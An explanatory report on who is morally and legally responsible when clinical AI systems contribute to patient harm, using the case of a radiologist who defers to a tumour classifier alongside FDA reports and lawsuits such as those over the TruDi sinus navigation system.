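# Responsibility gaps and blame for patient harm caused by clinical AI systems

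## What does it mean to blame someone for harm done with clinical AI?

Clinical AI systems are programs, usually built with machine learning, that produce a diagnosis, a risk score, a recommendation or a treatment decision for a patient. Doctors use them to find tumours on scans, detect abnormal heart rhythms and guide instruments during surgery. Their outputs are sometimes wrong, and occasionally an error contributes to an injury or a death. Ethicists and lawyers disagree about who is to blame in these cases, and they often mean different things by "blame".

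Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, explore the question through a hypothetical case, the deferential radiologist. A radiologist reviews a patient's X-ray and health information and suspects that the patient's tumour is malignant. An AI system with a proven record of diagnosing malignancy more accurately and with less bias classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. The radiologist knows that the system is more likely to be right than he is. Perhaps he has disagreed with it several times before and been wrong. So he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, the treatment comes too late, and the patient dies. Without the AI, the radiologist would have stood by his own reading.

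Nobody in this case seems lazy or reckless, yet the radiologist might have saved the patient by acting on his first judgement. Lang and colleagues set aside legal questions and ask whether the misdiagnosis is morally blameworthy and, if so, who should be blamed. They admit that the case is simpler than hospital practice, where committees of specialists often make high-risk decisions together.

### The people behind the output

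The radiologist is the only professional in the story, but several other people had a hand in what appeared on his screen.

The developer chose the training data, the tests, and which kind of mistake the system would make more often. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, uses the philosopher Andreas Matthias's example of a program for diagnosing lung cancer. Long before any particular patient arrives, its makers tune it to miss as few cancers as possible and accept more false alarms in return. The false alarms do not kill anyone, but they cause expense, distress and side effects from needless therapy.

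Whoever supplies the data determines, perhaps without realizing it, which patients the model learns from and how accurate the labels are. Lang and colleagues describe Google's mammography system, which learned from 91,000 mammograms of women in Britain and the United States whose diagnoses doctors already knew.

The regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a company may sell the product and on what evidence. By early 2026 the FDA had authorised at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI, twice the number at the end of 2022, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Tuoi Tre News. FDA rules do not require makers to test most of these devices on patients. Makers can instead point to an earlier authorised device, even one without AI. *Doctors want liability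 shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) notes that the agency oversees only software that meets the definition of a medical device, so it does not review some of the AI used in health care.

The hospital decides whether to buy the system, where to use it and whether its doctors must use it. Gaddas, Ben Dhiab and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in hospitals*, add that a hospital has a duty to validate and maintain what it buys and to train its staff to use it. The clinician then decides what to do about the output.

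The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the country, argued this autumn that clinicians' share of the responsibility is smaller than people assume. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that an AMA issue brief gave physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities because much of the development and deployment is outside physicians' control. The AMA represents the people who would otherwise be liable, so this argument is to be expected, but its description of who controls what still seems right.

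How much the clinician's role matters depends on the system. An assistive system advises a clinician, who decides. One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which ear, nose and throat surgeons use in sinus operations. Its software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks, and the surgeon moves the instruments. An autonomous system acts without a clinician checking each output. Doctronic is testing something closer to this in Utah, where its AI helps to renew prescriptions. In Tanner (2026), *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Brian Anderson, head of an industry body called the Coalition for Health AI, mentions Doctronic in connection with "semi-autonomous" uses. The company has taken out malpractice insurance, which Anderson sees as a sign that technology companies may come to accept some of the liability.

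Giubilini uses "autonomous" for a system that reaches its diagnosis by itself, in a way that neither users nor developers can follow, while a human still makes the final decision. The radiologist's system is autonomous in that sense, but in this report's terms it is assistive, because he could have ordered the biopsy.

### How an error reaches a patient

In the radiologist's case the output was wrong. Reports of wrong outputs from real devices are easy to find but hard to interpret. In June 2025 someone reported to the FDA that Sonio Detect, a program for analysing prenatal ultrasound images, was mislabelling fetal body parts. The report contains no claim that a patient was harmed, and the program's owner, Samsung Medison, said it indicates no safety issue. In at least 16 other reports, the AI in Medtronic heart monitors allegedly failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic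 reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one event. It attributed some of the others to how the data was displayed, and had told the FDA that some came from "user confusion". Outsiders have little means of telling whether an error came from the model, the display or the user, though each would put the blame on someone different.

A patient can also suffer because the doctor ignored a correct output. In the reverse of the radiologist's case, the system classifies the tumour as malignant, but he thinks it is benign and follows his own judgment, and the patient dies. A doctor in that position may be at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit, according to research that Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

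Sometimes the model works as its makers intended but the patient's record is incomplete or old. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation made with missing laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the physician may have no way to verify the inputs. The problem is worse in triage. A system that sorts patients by urgency, using their histories, vital signs and images, can misjudge how serious a case is without the attending doctor knowing, which leaves the doctor no output to disagree with.

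The last route is through the training data. Gaddas and colleagues warn that where the data under-represent a group of patients, the system can lead to worse decisions for that group. A good average record will not show this. The radiologist deferred only because of the system's record, and if his patient was unlike the people in the training set, that record was weaker evidence than he thought. The case as told does not say whether the patient was unlike them.

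### What is on record

The TruDi system is the best-documented example of alleged injury. The device had been on sale for about three years before its seller, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI. In those three years the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly after the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. Without the number of operations in each period, nobody can convert these counts into rates.

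Two patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinus operation in June 2022 in which, according to her suit, TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. An injury to a carotid artery allegedly led to a blood clot, and she had a stroke. Donna Fernihough had a similar operation with the same surgeon on 19 May 2023 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528*). She also alleges damage to a carotid artery and a stroke the same day. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system and did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence connecting the AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' allegations, and both cases were still open when it published in February 2026.

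The roles of developer, hospital and clinician are not cleanly separate in these lawsuits. The surgeon had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 from it over ten years, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. Fernihough alleges that the surgeon warned the company of unresolved problems before it added the AI, and that the company set itself a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether he gave the warning. If he did, both he and the company knew more about the system's weaknesses than most users would.

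Nobody knows how many such cases there are. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the agency's list of AI products. In at least 115 of them, the filer pointed to problems with software, algorithms or programming. But the list is incomplete, several reports may describe one incident, many lack detail, and the FDA cautions that they cannot be used alone to place blame. Recalls are firmer evidence of defects, though not of injuries. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

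Lawsuits give a quite different picture. In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) searched two trackers of American litigation and a public database of AI incidents for cases in which AI affected a task that physicians normally perform. They kept 31 entries, 12 for lawsuits and 19 for reported harms, though two of the lawsuits seem to be counted twice because both trackers list them. Most involved tools that no treating doctor had chosen or used. Insurers had denied claims based on an AI prediction, sometimes against the doctor's judgement of how long an elderly patient needed to recover. State agencies had cut disabled people's benefits. This fits the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, according to which the group's physicians thought mainly of devices and decision support in 2018, before administrative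 uses spread among hospitals and insurers.

None of the 31 was a claim against a physician for a decision made with an AI tool, but this does not mean that such harms never happen. Neither TruDi suit is among the twelve entries, either because of timing or because the trackers missed them. A death like the one in the radiologist's case would probably be missing from all of these counts, because the system did not malfunction in a way that a user would report. It made an error of the kind that even a very accurate system makes. The family might never learn that software had played a part, since patients can be unaware of AI's role in their care, as Gaddas and colleagues point out.

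### Senses of responsibility

Suppose that the family does find out, and asks who is responsible. They might be asking several things.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child he could not reasonably have avoided. We would still think badly of the driver if he shrugged and drove on. He ought to feel regret, apologise to the parents and explain how he was driving, which is puzzling if people owe apologies only for what they are responsible for. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, whose reading Giubilini adopts, explains this by separating blameworthiness from answerability. A person is blameworthy when the harm reflects some fault in what they did, cared about or neglected. On Kiener's account, a person is answerable when they caused a harm they had an obligation to prevent, whether or not they were at fault, so the driver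 is answerable but not blameworthy.

Kiener adds a second case to show that causing a harm is not enough. You open a door, and it breaks a vase that somebody had left behind it. You caused the damage, but nobody has a standing obligation to guard against vases behind doors, so you owe no explanation. (One might well apologise anyway, and it is not obvious that this would be mere politeness. Kiener's line between the two cases is less sharp than he needs it to be.)

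The philosopher David Shoemaker draws finer distinctions. An action is *attributable* to someone when it expresses their character or values in a way that opens them to praise or blame. Giubilini's example is a driver who speeds to get home for a football match and hits someone. The speeding shows too little concern for other people's safety. Someone is *answerable* when it makes sense to ask for their reasons, typically because they have let down an expectation that matters in a relationship, like a husband who misses his wife's hint about an anniversary present. Someone is *accountable* when others may go further and demand an explanation or impose a penalty, because the conduct broke a norm that defines the relationship. Shoemaker's example is a husband who cheats. Shoemaker bases answerability on a person's reasons, while Kiener bases it on an obligation and its breach, but in medicine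 both accounts mostly apply to the same people.

Legal liability is separate from all of these. It is a duty to compensate, and a company can have that duty even if nobody in it deserves blame.

Clinical AI software can be among the causes of a death, but according to Giubilini, nobody can morally blame a tool, strike it off a professional register or punish it. Gaddas and colleagues add that a patient can't sue the software, because it has no legal personality and no assets to pay with.

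### What the radiologist knew and could control

Most philosophers hold that a person is responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts, or should have known them, and had enough control to affect the outcome. Ignorance excuses a person only when it is not their own fault, and the same is true of lack of control. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act that culpably worsens one's own knowledge a "benighting act". A radiologist who skipped the hospital's training on which tumours the system tends to miss would have committed one, and could not use the resulting ignorance as an excuse. The TruDi suits raise both what people knew and what they should have known. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon, by his own records, "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Fernihough alleges that the company "knew or should have known" that the AI made the system unreliable.

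Knowledge and control are better read as conditions for blame, though Giubilini at one point treats them as conditions for every sense of responsibility. The lorry driver could neither foresee the death nor reasonably prevent it, so if he is answerable, at least one sense of responsibility does not require them.

The radiologist who deferred to the AI helped cause the patient's death, as did everyone whose decisions shaped its output. If the radiologist had recommended a biopsy, the patient might have lived.

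The doctor had control over whether to defer to the system, because nobody forced him to. But he did not know that this output was one of the rare wrong ones, and because the system is opaque, he could not have found out by looking at its reasons. Lang and colleagues still see culpability in the choice to adopt or refuse such a system. They argue that whoever adopts an opaque system chooses not to see why it errs, and whoever refuses it chooses to stay with human error and bias, so everyone is culpably ignorant of something. This stretches Smith's idea considerably. If a doctor would be ignorant of something either way and takes the option that misses fewer cancers, it is hard to say what he did wrong.

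The more ordinary criticism that he was careless to skip the biopsy seems stronger. A biopsy might have been worthwhile even though the system was more accurate than he was. If the chance of cancer, given both his suspicion and the output, was still one in ten and the biopsy was safe, skipping it was careless, but it was sensible if the chance was one in a thousand and the procedure was risky. Lang and colleagues do not give these numbers. On the facts they do give, he was trying to do the best for his patient and had good evidence for his choice, so most people would probably not call him blameworthy.

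He is answerable even so. A doctor has a professional obligation to prevent harm to patients, and his decision contributed to this one. His answer might be that he used a diagnostic tool better than his own eye, and it might be a good answer. Lang and colleagues suggest something warmer. In the words they write for him he admits that he did not recommend a biopsy, says "I believed I was sparing you an invasive surgery", and apologises for having failed in his charge as the patient's doctor. (They address the speech to the patient, who in their own case is dead, so he would have to make it to the family.)

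The doctor is also accountable, because looking after the patient's interests defines their relationship. The family, the hospital and his professional body may all demand an account, and may impose consequences on him if they find it unsatisfactory. He was still accountable even if they accept his account. As Giubilini points out, a doctor whom the relevant tribunal clears has still answered to it.

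A court would decide whether the radiologist is liable by comparing his conduct with the standard of care for radiologists, and it might never consider what he deserves. His liability could also depend on documents he has never read. Bettelheim reports that in a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors.

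## Why might no one be responsible when the AI errs?

The radiologist could not tell that this output was wrong, and neither could the people who built the system. They knew roughly how often it erred, but not that it would be wrong about this patient. If responsibility requires knowledge and control, perhaps nobody had enough of either. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. It seems that someone should be responsible for the harm, yet no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

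### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004) introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for what happens, and if it does not, the manufacturer is. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The operator has control over the thing because he knows what it will do from the operating manual (or, for candles, from common knowledge).

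Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. A learning machine can change the rules by which it acts while it is in operation.
3. So neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control well enough what it will do in a particular case.
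4. So neither of them is responsible for what it does in such cases.

Matthias attributes the faulty behaviour to the machine but does not propose blaming it, so nobody is left to blame. He also thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, because tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for simpler programs. He treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, since a company can be liable without being morally to blame.

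The example that best fits the argument is a lift system that keeps adjusting to traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but it could not have foreseen this wait.

Matthias's medical example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images of cells taken by needle biopsy. It is meant for places that have no experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas, and its makers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Matthias says that if the program wrongly diagnoses someone with cancer, the programmer is not responsible, having done the best anyone could with a system whose limits were clear beforehand. A human expert could check every result and take responsibility for it, but then nobody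 would need the program.

This example does not fit the argument well. The program's makers decided before releasing it to accept more false alarms, and the program did not produce this one by rewriting its rules in the clinic. If the makers are blameless, it is because their choice was reasonable, not because they lacked control. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because its benefits seem to outweigh its risks.

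### From the battlefield to the clinic

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He imagines an autonomous military aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and in any case a truly autonomous weapon can do things its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer sent the aircraft into action, but if it really selects its own targets, the officer did not control which people it killed. Sparrow argues that we could hold the machine itself responsible only if we could punish it, and could punish it only if it could suffer. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths.

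Sparrow's argument is easy to apply to the developer, the clinician and the clinical AI system. The developer disclosed the error rate, the radiologist did not produce the classification, and nobody can punish software. Sparrow discusses a case quite close to the radiologist's, in which a fighter pilot relies on an AI display to tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones. The pilot decides whether to fire, but Sparrow doubts that this settles who is responsible if the display is wrong. The radiologist, however, had more time than a pilot and could have ordered a biopsy.

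Another part of the analogy counts against a responsibility gap. Sparrow distinguishes a weapon that chooses its own targets from one that is merely unpredictable. Artillery shells sometimes land in the wrong place, but the officer who orders the barrage accepts that risk and remains responsible. A tumour classifier seems much more like the shell, because it has no goals of its own and its errors are a known risk of using it. By Sparrow's own reasoning, then, whoever decided to use the system, which might be the hospital, should be responsible. His ethical conclusion is also hard to apply to medicine, because patients may gain a great deal from a system that misses fewer cancers, whereas the surrendering soldiers gain nothing from the aircraft.

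### Do medical systems learn in use?

Matthias's second premise is false of most medical AI devices today. Healthcare Dive reported at the end of 2024 that the AI devices then on the American market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change over time. FDA rules encourage this. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that wants to change it generally has to file again.

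Since 2022 the law has allowed an exception for manufacturers that submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will assess them. The manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new application. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University found such plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Even a device with a plan is not quite what Matthias had in mind, because the manufacturer has set out in advance what may change.

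Systems built on large language models, which generate text in reply to a question or instruction, are less settled. As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, the broader category to which these models belong. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by November. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. If the groups are right, makers can know much more about how their products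 behave than Matthias argues.

Clinicians may also use language models that the FDA does not review, but these do not usually learn from each consultation either. A company trains a model, releases it, and later replaces it with another version. Somebody at the company decides to make that change, which distinguishes the model from Matthias's machine. The two might look alike to a doctor, because the same question can get a different answer next month.

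So for most of medicine the argument has to rest on opacity. Matthias provides part of the support by pointing out that nobody writes down the rules a neural network follows. Its makers can run test cases and observe the outputs, but they cannot inspect what it has learned or, more importantly, what it has failed to learn. The second premise then becomes that nobody can tell which of the system's outputs will be wrong, even if its rules never change.

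If one in 200 of the "benign" results from the radiologist's system is wrong, the developer can expect about 50 missed cancers in the next 10,000 such results, but cannot say which patients will have them. In his discussion of lifts, Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it cannot rule out error. That seems too quick, because the error rate helps people judge whether it was reasonable to sell the system, buy it or defer to it, even though it does not let anyone prevent a particular death.

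A fixed system is also easier to test than one that keeps changing. Although the overall rate is one in 200, it may be one in 20 for a group of patients on whom the developer never tested the system. If so, the developer would be at fault for not knowing, and there would be no responsibility gap. The argument from opacity therefore covers fewer cases than Matthias's original argument, because it applies only to errors that proper testing would not have revealed. The radiologist's case may be one of these.

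### Weakened knowledge and control

In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) apply the two conditions in more detail to a hospital system, AI Clinician, which Imperial College London developed for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It uses 48 items from a patient's record to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for each four-hour period. In 2020 it was still experimental, and no doctor was following its advice. Its developers used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that Matthias expected to erase the line between training and use. But they trained it on the records of past patients, so it did not learn on the ward.

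A doctor using AI Clinician would make the final decision about treatment, and Habli and colleagues accept that the doctor meets both conditions for that decision. But by then the program has interpreted the data, and the doctor cannot change how it does this or see how it got from the data to a dose. The program may also miss things that matter, such as fluid losses that never reach the electronic record. It might also recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged.

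The developers cannot fully specify what the program should do, because doctors disagree about the best treatment for sepsis and their views keep changing. Before anyone uses a system, safety engineers usually write a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence that the system is safe. But staff may work differently once a hospital adopts the system, and the assumptions in the safety case may no longer hold. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved "robustly" meets the traditional conditions for responsibility.

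The argument for a responsibility gap depends heavily on the word "robustly". It gives good reason to think that everyone has less knowledge and control than the traditional picture assumes, but it does not show that everyone has too little to be responsible, or how much would be enough. A doctor who can see that a patient is waterlogged and gives more fluid anyway knows enough to be blameworthy, so that case is not an example of a gap. The radiologist's case is harder, because he had good reason to discount his own suspicion.

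They are more convincing when they argue that leaving the final decision to a human may help little. The program adds little if the doctor works out the right treatment independently, and the doctor's knowledge and control are even weaker if he or she accepts the recommendation blindly. A doctor could instead check only the recommendations that seem surprising. But the radiologist did notice that the system disagreed with him, and noticing this did not help.

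### The problem of many hands

Responsibility gaps can also arise in organisations that use no AI. Dennis Thompson (1980) and Mark Bovens (1998) wrote about the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that each contribution is too small, or too hard to trace, for anyone to be blamed. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in this way long before machine learning.

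Suppose a few people mislabelled some of the scans used to train the radiologist's system. The developer then tested it on slightly too few patients, the hospital postponed an update, and a manager shortened the time allowed for each scan. Each lapse is minor, and none would have killed the patient on its own.

This is a different problem from Matthias's, although the two often occur together. Matthias's problem would remain even if one person had designed, trained, sold and used the system, because that person still could not have predicted the error. A faulty paper checklist for reading scans, written by a committee, could raise only the other problem. Anybody could follow the checklist's logic, so opacity would not excuse anyone, yet it might be impossible to say whose mistake it was. The committee as a whole may have plenty of control in such a case, but no individual has enough of it.

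Small contributions to an error also have different consequences from untraceable ones. If the only problem is that nobody can trace the error, someone may well be blameworthy even though the family cannot find out who. Better records would help. The disputed reports about Medtronic's heart monitors may be an example. A responsibility gap exists only if nobody would be responsible even once all the facts were known.

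AI involves more people in clinical decisions, because several organisations can supply data and software at different points. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found thirteen papers that left responsibility with the clinician. Only two noted that influence over clinical decisions was spreading to vendors, developers, implementers and the people who design hospital workflows.

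Vague language can also make the problem worse. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States who build, study or use health care AI about "agentic" systems, which companies promote as able to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The interviewees disagreed on what "agentic" meant, and in practice humans oversaw nearly everything the systems did. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that this confusion lets developers, regulators and the organisations that deploy the systems place responsibility elsewhere. That is an interpretation of a small set of interviews, but it seems plausible. For example, if a company calls its product autonomous when selling it and a mere aid after an accident, the difficulty of assigning responsibility has little to do with how the software works.

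### Which responsibility is missing?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. His is the *culpability gap*, in which nobody deserves blame because everyone has a legitimate excuse. A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain their conduct to those who ask, as when a doctor cannot say why the system she used reached its diagnosis. This kind of accountability is closer to what Kiener and Shoemaker call answerability. A *public accountability gap* arises when public bodies owe citizens an explanation but rely on private software that they cannot explain. The American state agencies that cut disabled people's benefits may have been in this position. An *active responsibility gap* arises when people who design or use AI do not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or lack the ability or motivation to prevent it.

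One of these gaps can exist without another. For example, the radiologist may be blameless but still able to explain why he deferred. An active responsibility gap can even close a culpability gap. If the developer never considered who would check the system's performance on new kinds of patient, the developer can be blamed for that neglect.

Lang and colleagues divide the gaps by task. Doctors ordinarily have a duty to prevent mistakes, explain their diagnoses, account for harm and stop errors from recurring. But people have a duty to do something only if they can do it, and with an opaque system it is unclear whether anyone can do these things. The dispute over whether responsibility gaps exist is partly about whether this leaves a gap or just means that nobody had the duty. Lang and colleagues think it leaves four gaps, and each of them appears in the radiologist's case.

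The *anticipatory gap* is the inability to foresee when, where or for whom the system will fail, and to act in time. The radiologist saw a confident "benign" result and the developer knew only the error rates, so neither could have foreseen that the system would be wrong about this patient. But both knew that some confident results would be wrong, and the hospital could have required a second opinion whenever a radiologist strongly disagreed with the system.

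The *explanatory gap* would have appeared if the patient had asked why the tumour seemed benign. The radiologist could have described the system's track record, but not explained how it reached this result. Lang and colleagues connect this to informed consent. If consent includes a right to hear the reasons for a diagnosis, the patient could not have properly consented.

The *retrospective accountability gap* arises after the death. The family may want an apology, compensation or a change in the rules, but everyone they approach can say with some justification that they acted reasonably. The radiologist still owes them an answer, but there may be no one who owes them more than that.

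The *corrective gap* concerns preventing the next such death. A radiologist who misreads a scan can often work out what he overlooked and watch for it in future. Lang and colleagues say that nobody can determine why an opaque system misclassified a particular scan, or instruct it not to misclassify similar ones. This is somewhat overstated, because a developer can add missed cancers to the training data, retrain the system and measure whether it misses fewer. Lang and colleagues later ask developers to do roughly this. It is much harder to show that the new version has stopped making the underlying mistake and doesn't just get this scan right. In the United States, the developer might also have to file a new application with the FDA before hospitals could use the corrected version, which would cause a delay unrelated to opacity.

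## Are these responsibility gaps real?

Many philosophers think these gaps do not exist, or matter less than Matthias feared. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) lists five works that deny or challenge them, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that autonomous AI does not create a responsibility gap. Some critics say someone is responsible for the patient's death, while others say nobody did anything wrong, so there is nothing to be responsible for. Both claims can be true of the radiologist only if the critics mean different things by "responsible".

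### Delegating to a machine

Even if nobody could foresee the error, somebody decided to use the machine. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argued in *The Control Paradox* (2021) that people who hand a task to a machine keep all the responsibility they would have had for doing it themselves. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, adapts one of his examples. Hospital managers let a machine decide how much to spend on treatments for different illnesses, and something later goes wrong. The managers would be responsible if they had chosen the allocation themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using the machine should change that. The manufacturer may be responsible too, if the software was faulty, but this does not reduce the managers' responsibility.

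Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer made a similar argument in 2017. According to Giubilini, they see opacity as just one of the things people should consider when deciding whether to use a machine.

So the radiologist is responsible, because he chose to defer to the AI, but that doesn't settle whether he is to blame. Suppose he had read the scan carefully without AI and wrongly concluded that the tumour was benign. He would have owed the family an explanation, but we would hardly blame him if most competent radiologists would have made the same mistake. Likewise, he may be blameless when he defers to the AI, even if deferring leaves his responsibility unchanged.

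Lang and colleagues call this kind of argument "tracing", because it follows the causes of a harm back to a person. They object that causing a harm is not enough for moral responsibility, and that the causes lead back to many people. This is true, but Di Nucci's argument relies on the delegator's choice and not only on causation. Their other objection is better. If doctors use a computer to run a weighted lottery for scarce treatment, they have already decided how to allocate it, and the computer only draws the lots, which they could also do by throwing darts at a board. The radiologist hadn't yet decided what to do when he looked at the output, and he used it to make up his mind.

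Lang and colleagues find it strange to argue that a clinician is more responsible because he was working with the system or supervising it. If he and the system reached the decision together, that seems a reason to give him less than the full blame. He gets all of it only because the software can't be blamed. They think some responsibility is left over, and that this is the responsibility gap.

This treats blame as a fixed amount to be shared out, which is doubtful. If two surgeons both forget to count the swabs, each can be fully to blame. If a doctor reasonably relies on a blood test that turns out to be wrong, he is less to blame than if he had guessed, but nobody assumes that the rest of the blame must fall on someone else. Even a human colleague who had called the tumour benign would deserve blame only if he had been at fault.

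Danaher's simpler reply to Di Nucci is that the decision to delegate is separate from the decision that follows. Two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide their land may be right to appoint an arbitrator, even if the arbitrator then divides it badly. In the same way, the radiologist may have been right to defer to the system although its output was wrong. But the farmers can ask the arbitrator to justify the ruling and can blame him if he was careless, while the radiologist can do neither with the system. Tracing responsibility back to the radiologist gives the family someone to question, but it does not show that he deserves blame.

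### Meeting the standard of care

Another argument that responsibility gaps are not real starts from the fact that no test is perfect. Factories accept a certain proportion of faulty goods, and the FDA sets such limits for surgical masks and gloves. If the limit for diagnostic errors were 2.5%, a system that misdiagnosed 250 of every 10,000 patients would meet it, and medicine would have agreed to tolerate those errors.

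Doctors also have a standard of care, the level of conduct expected of a reasonable clinician in the circumstances. Suppose the radiologist's system has passed proper validation, tests in clinical use show that it improves patient outcomes, and deferring to it has become accepted practice. Then the radiologist acted as a good radiologist would when he deferred to it, even though the patient died.

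Lang and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because it assumes that any standard medicine accepts is morally good enough. Their reply is fair as a warning, because a missed cancer is harder to remedy than a torn glove, which a nurse can throw away.

But the reply does not show that there is a gap. If the standard was too low, the people who set it may be to blame, and so may those who followed it when they should have known better. If it was high enough, nobody did wrong. There would be a gap only if the standard was too low and nobody could have known. It is not obvious that we should call such a standard too low, rather than a reasonable standard that turned out badly.

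### Opaque doctors and opaque drugs

Since most medical systems do not learn in use, the case for a responsibility gap rests mainly on opacity. The philosopher Alex London pointed out in 2019 that opacity is not new in medicine. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) quote his examples in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London says clinical judgement is similar, because a doctor often forms an overall impression of a patient that is neither very transparent nor well documented.

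In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) argues against both those who want to halt AI because of the gap and those who want to bridge it. According to Giubilini, part of Tigard's reasoning is that human decisions are often opaque too, for example when a doctor has an unconscious bias, and we still hold doctors responsible for those decisions. The radiologist's suspicion that the tumour was malignant may have been partly a hunch. If he had acted on it and been wrong, nobody would have said there was a responsibility gap because his reasoning was opaque.

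Lang and colleagues answer that this comparison assumes doctors' opacity is not a problem, when it may be one too. They accept that the comparison exposes a possible double standard. A patient who asks why lithium works gets no full answer either. If that is an explanatory gap, the comparison shows only that medicine had such gaps long before AI.

Sparrow and Hatherley deny that there is a responsibility gap, but they still think that opacity disadvantages patients. Patients increasingly want to make their own choices, or at least to share in them, and for that they need reasons. The radiologist could have explained his own judgment by pointing to whatever on the X-ray worried him, and the patient could have asked how worrying it was. He could support the system's answer only by citing its track record.

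*Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further in denying that the problem is new. It argues that the responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether collectives can be responsible. This argument fits a hospital where many people made small mistakes, but Matthias's problem would remain even if one person had done everything.

### Software as a fallible tool

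Sparrow and Hatherley's own argument against responsibility gaps is perhaps the most natural one for a doctor. Sparrow does not dismiss such gaps in general, having argued that killer robots create one. But he and Hatherley point out that doctors routinely act under uncertainty. If a cancer does not respond to a drug and the patient dies, the doctor is responsible for the decision to use the drug, and whether he deserves blame depends on whether what he knew justified it. They see no reason to treat an AI system differently. A gap would arise only if the system had agency, or something close enough to it that the system might sometimes be morally responsible itself, and no foreseeable medical AI is like that.

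Sparrow and Hatherley therefore divide responsibility as they would for any complex technology. The designer is responsible for how the system performs, the hospital and the doctor usually share responsibility for using it, and the treating doctor is responsible for acting on the output. When a patient dies, we ask whether any of them failed to meet their obligations. Sometimes none of them did, even though the system behaved in a way that nobody anticipated. They compare this to an allergic reaction that nobody could reasonably have expected, which is terrible for the patient but which nobody calls a responsibility gap.

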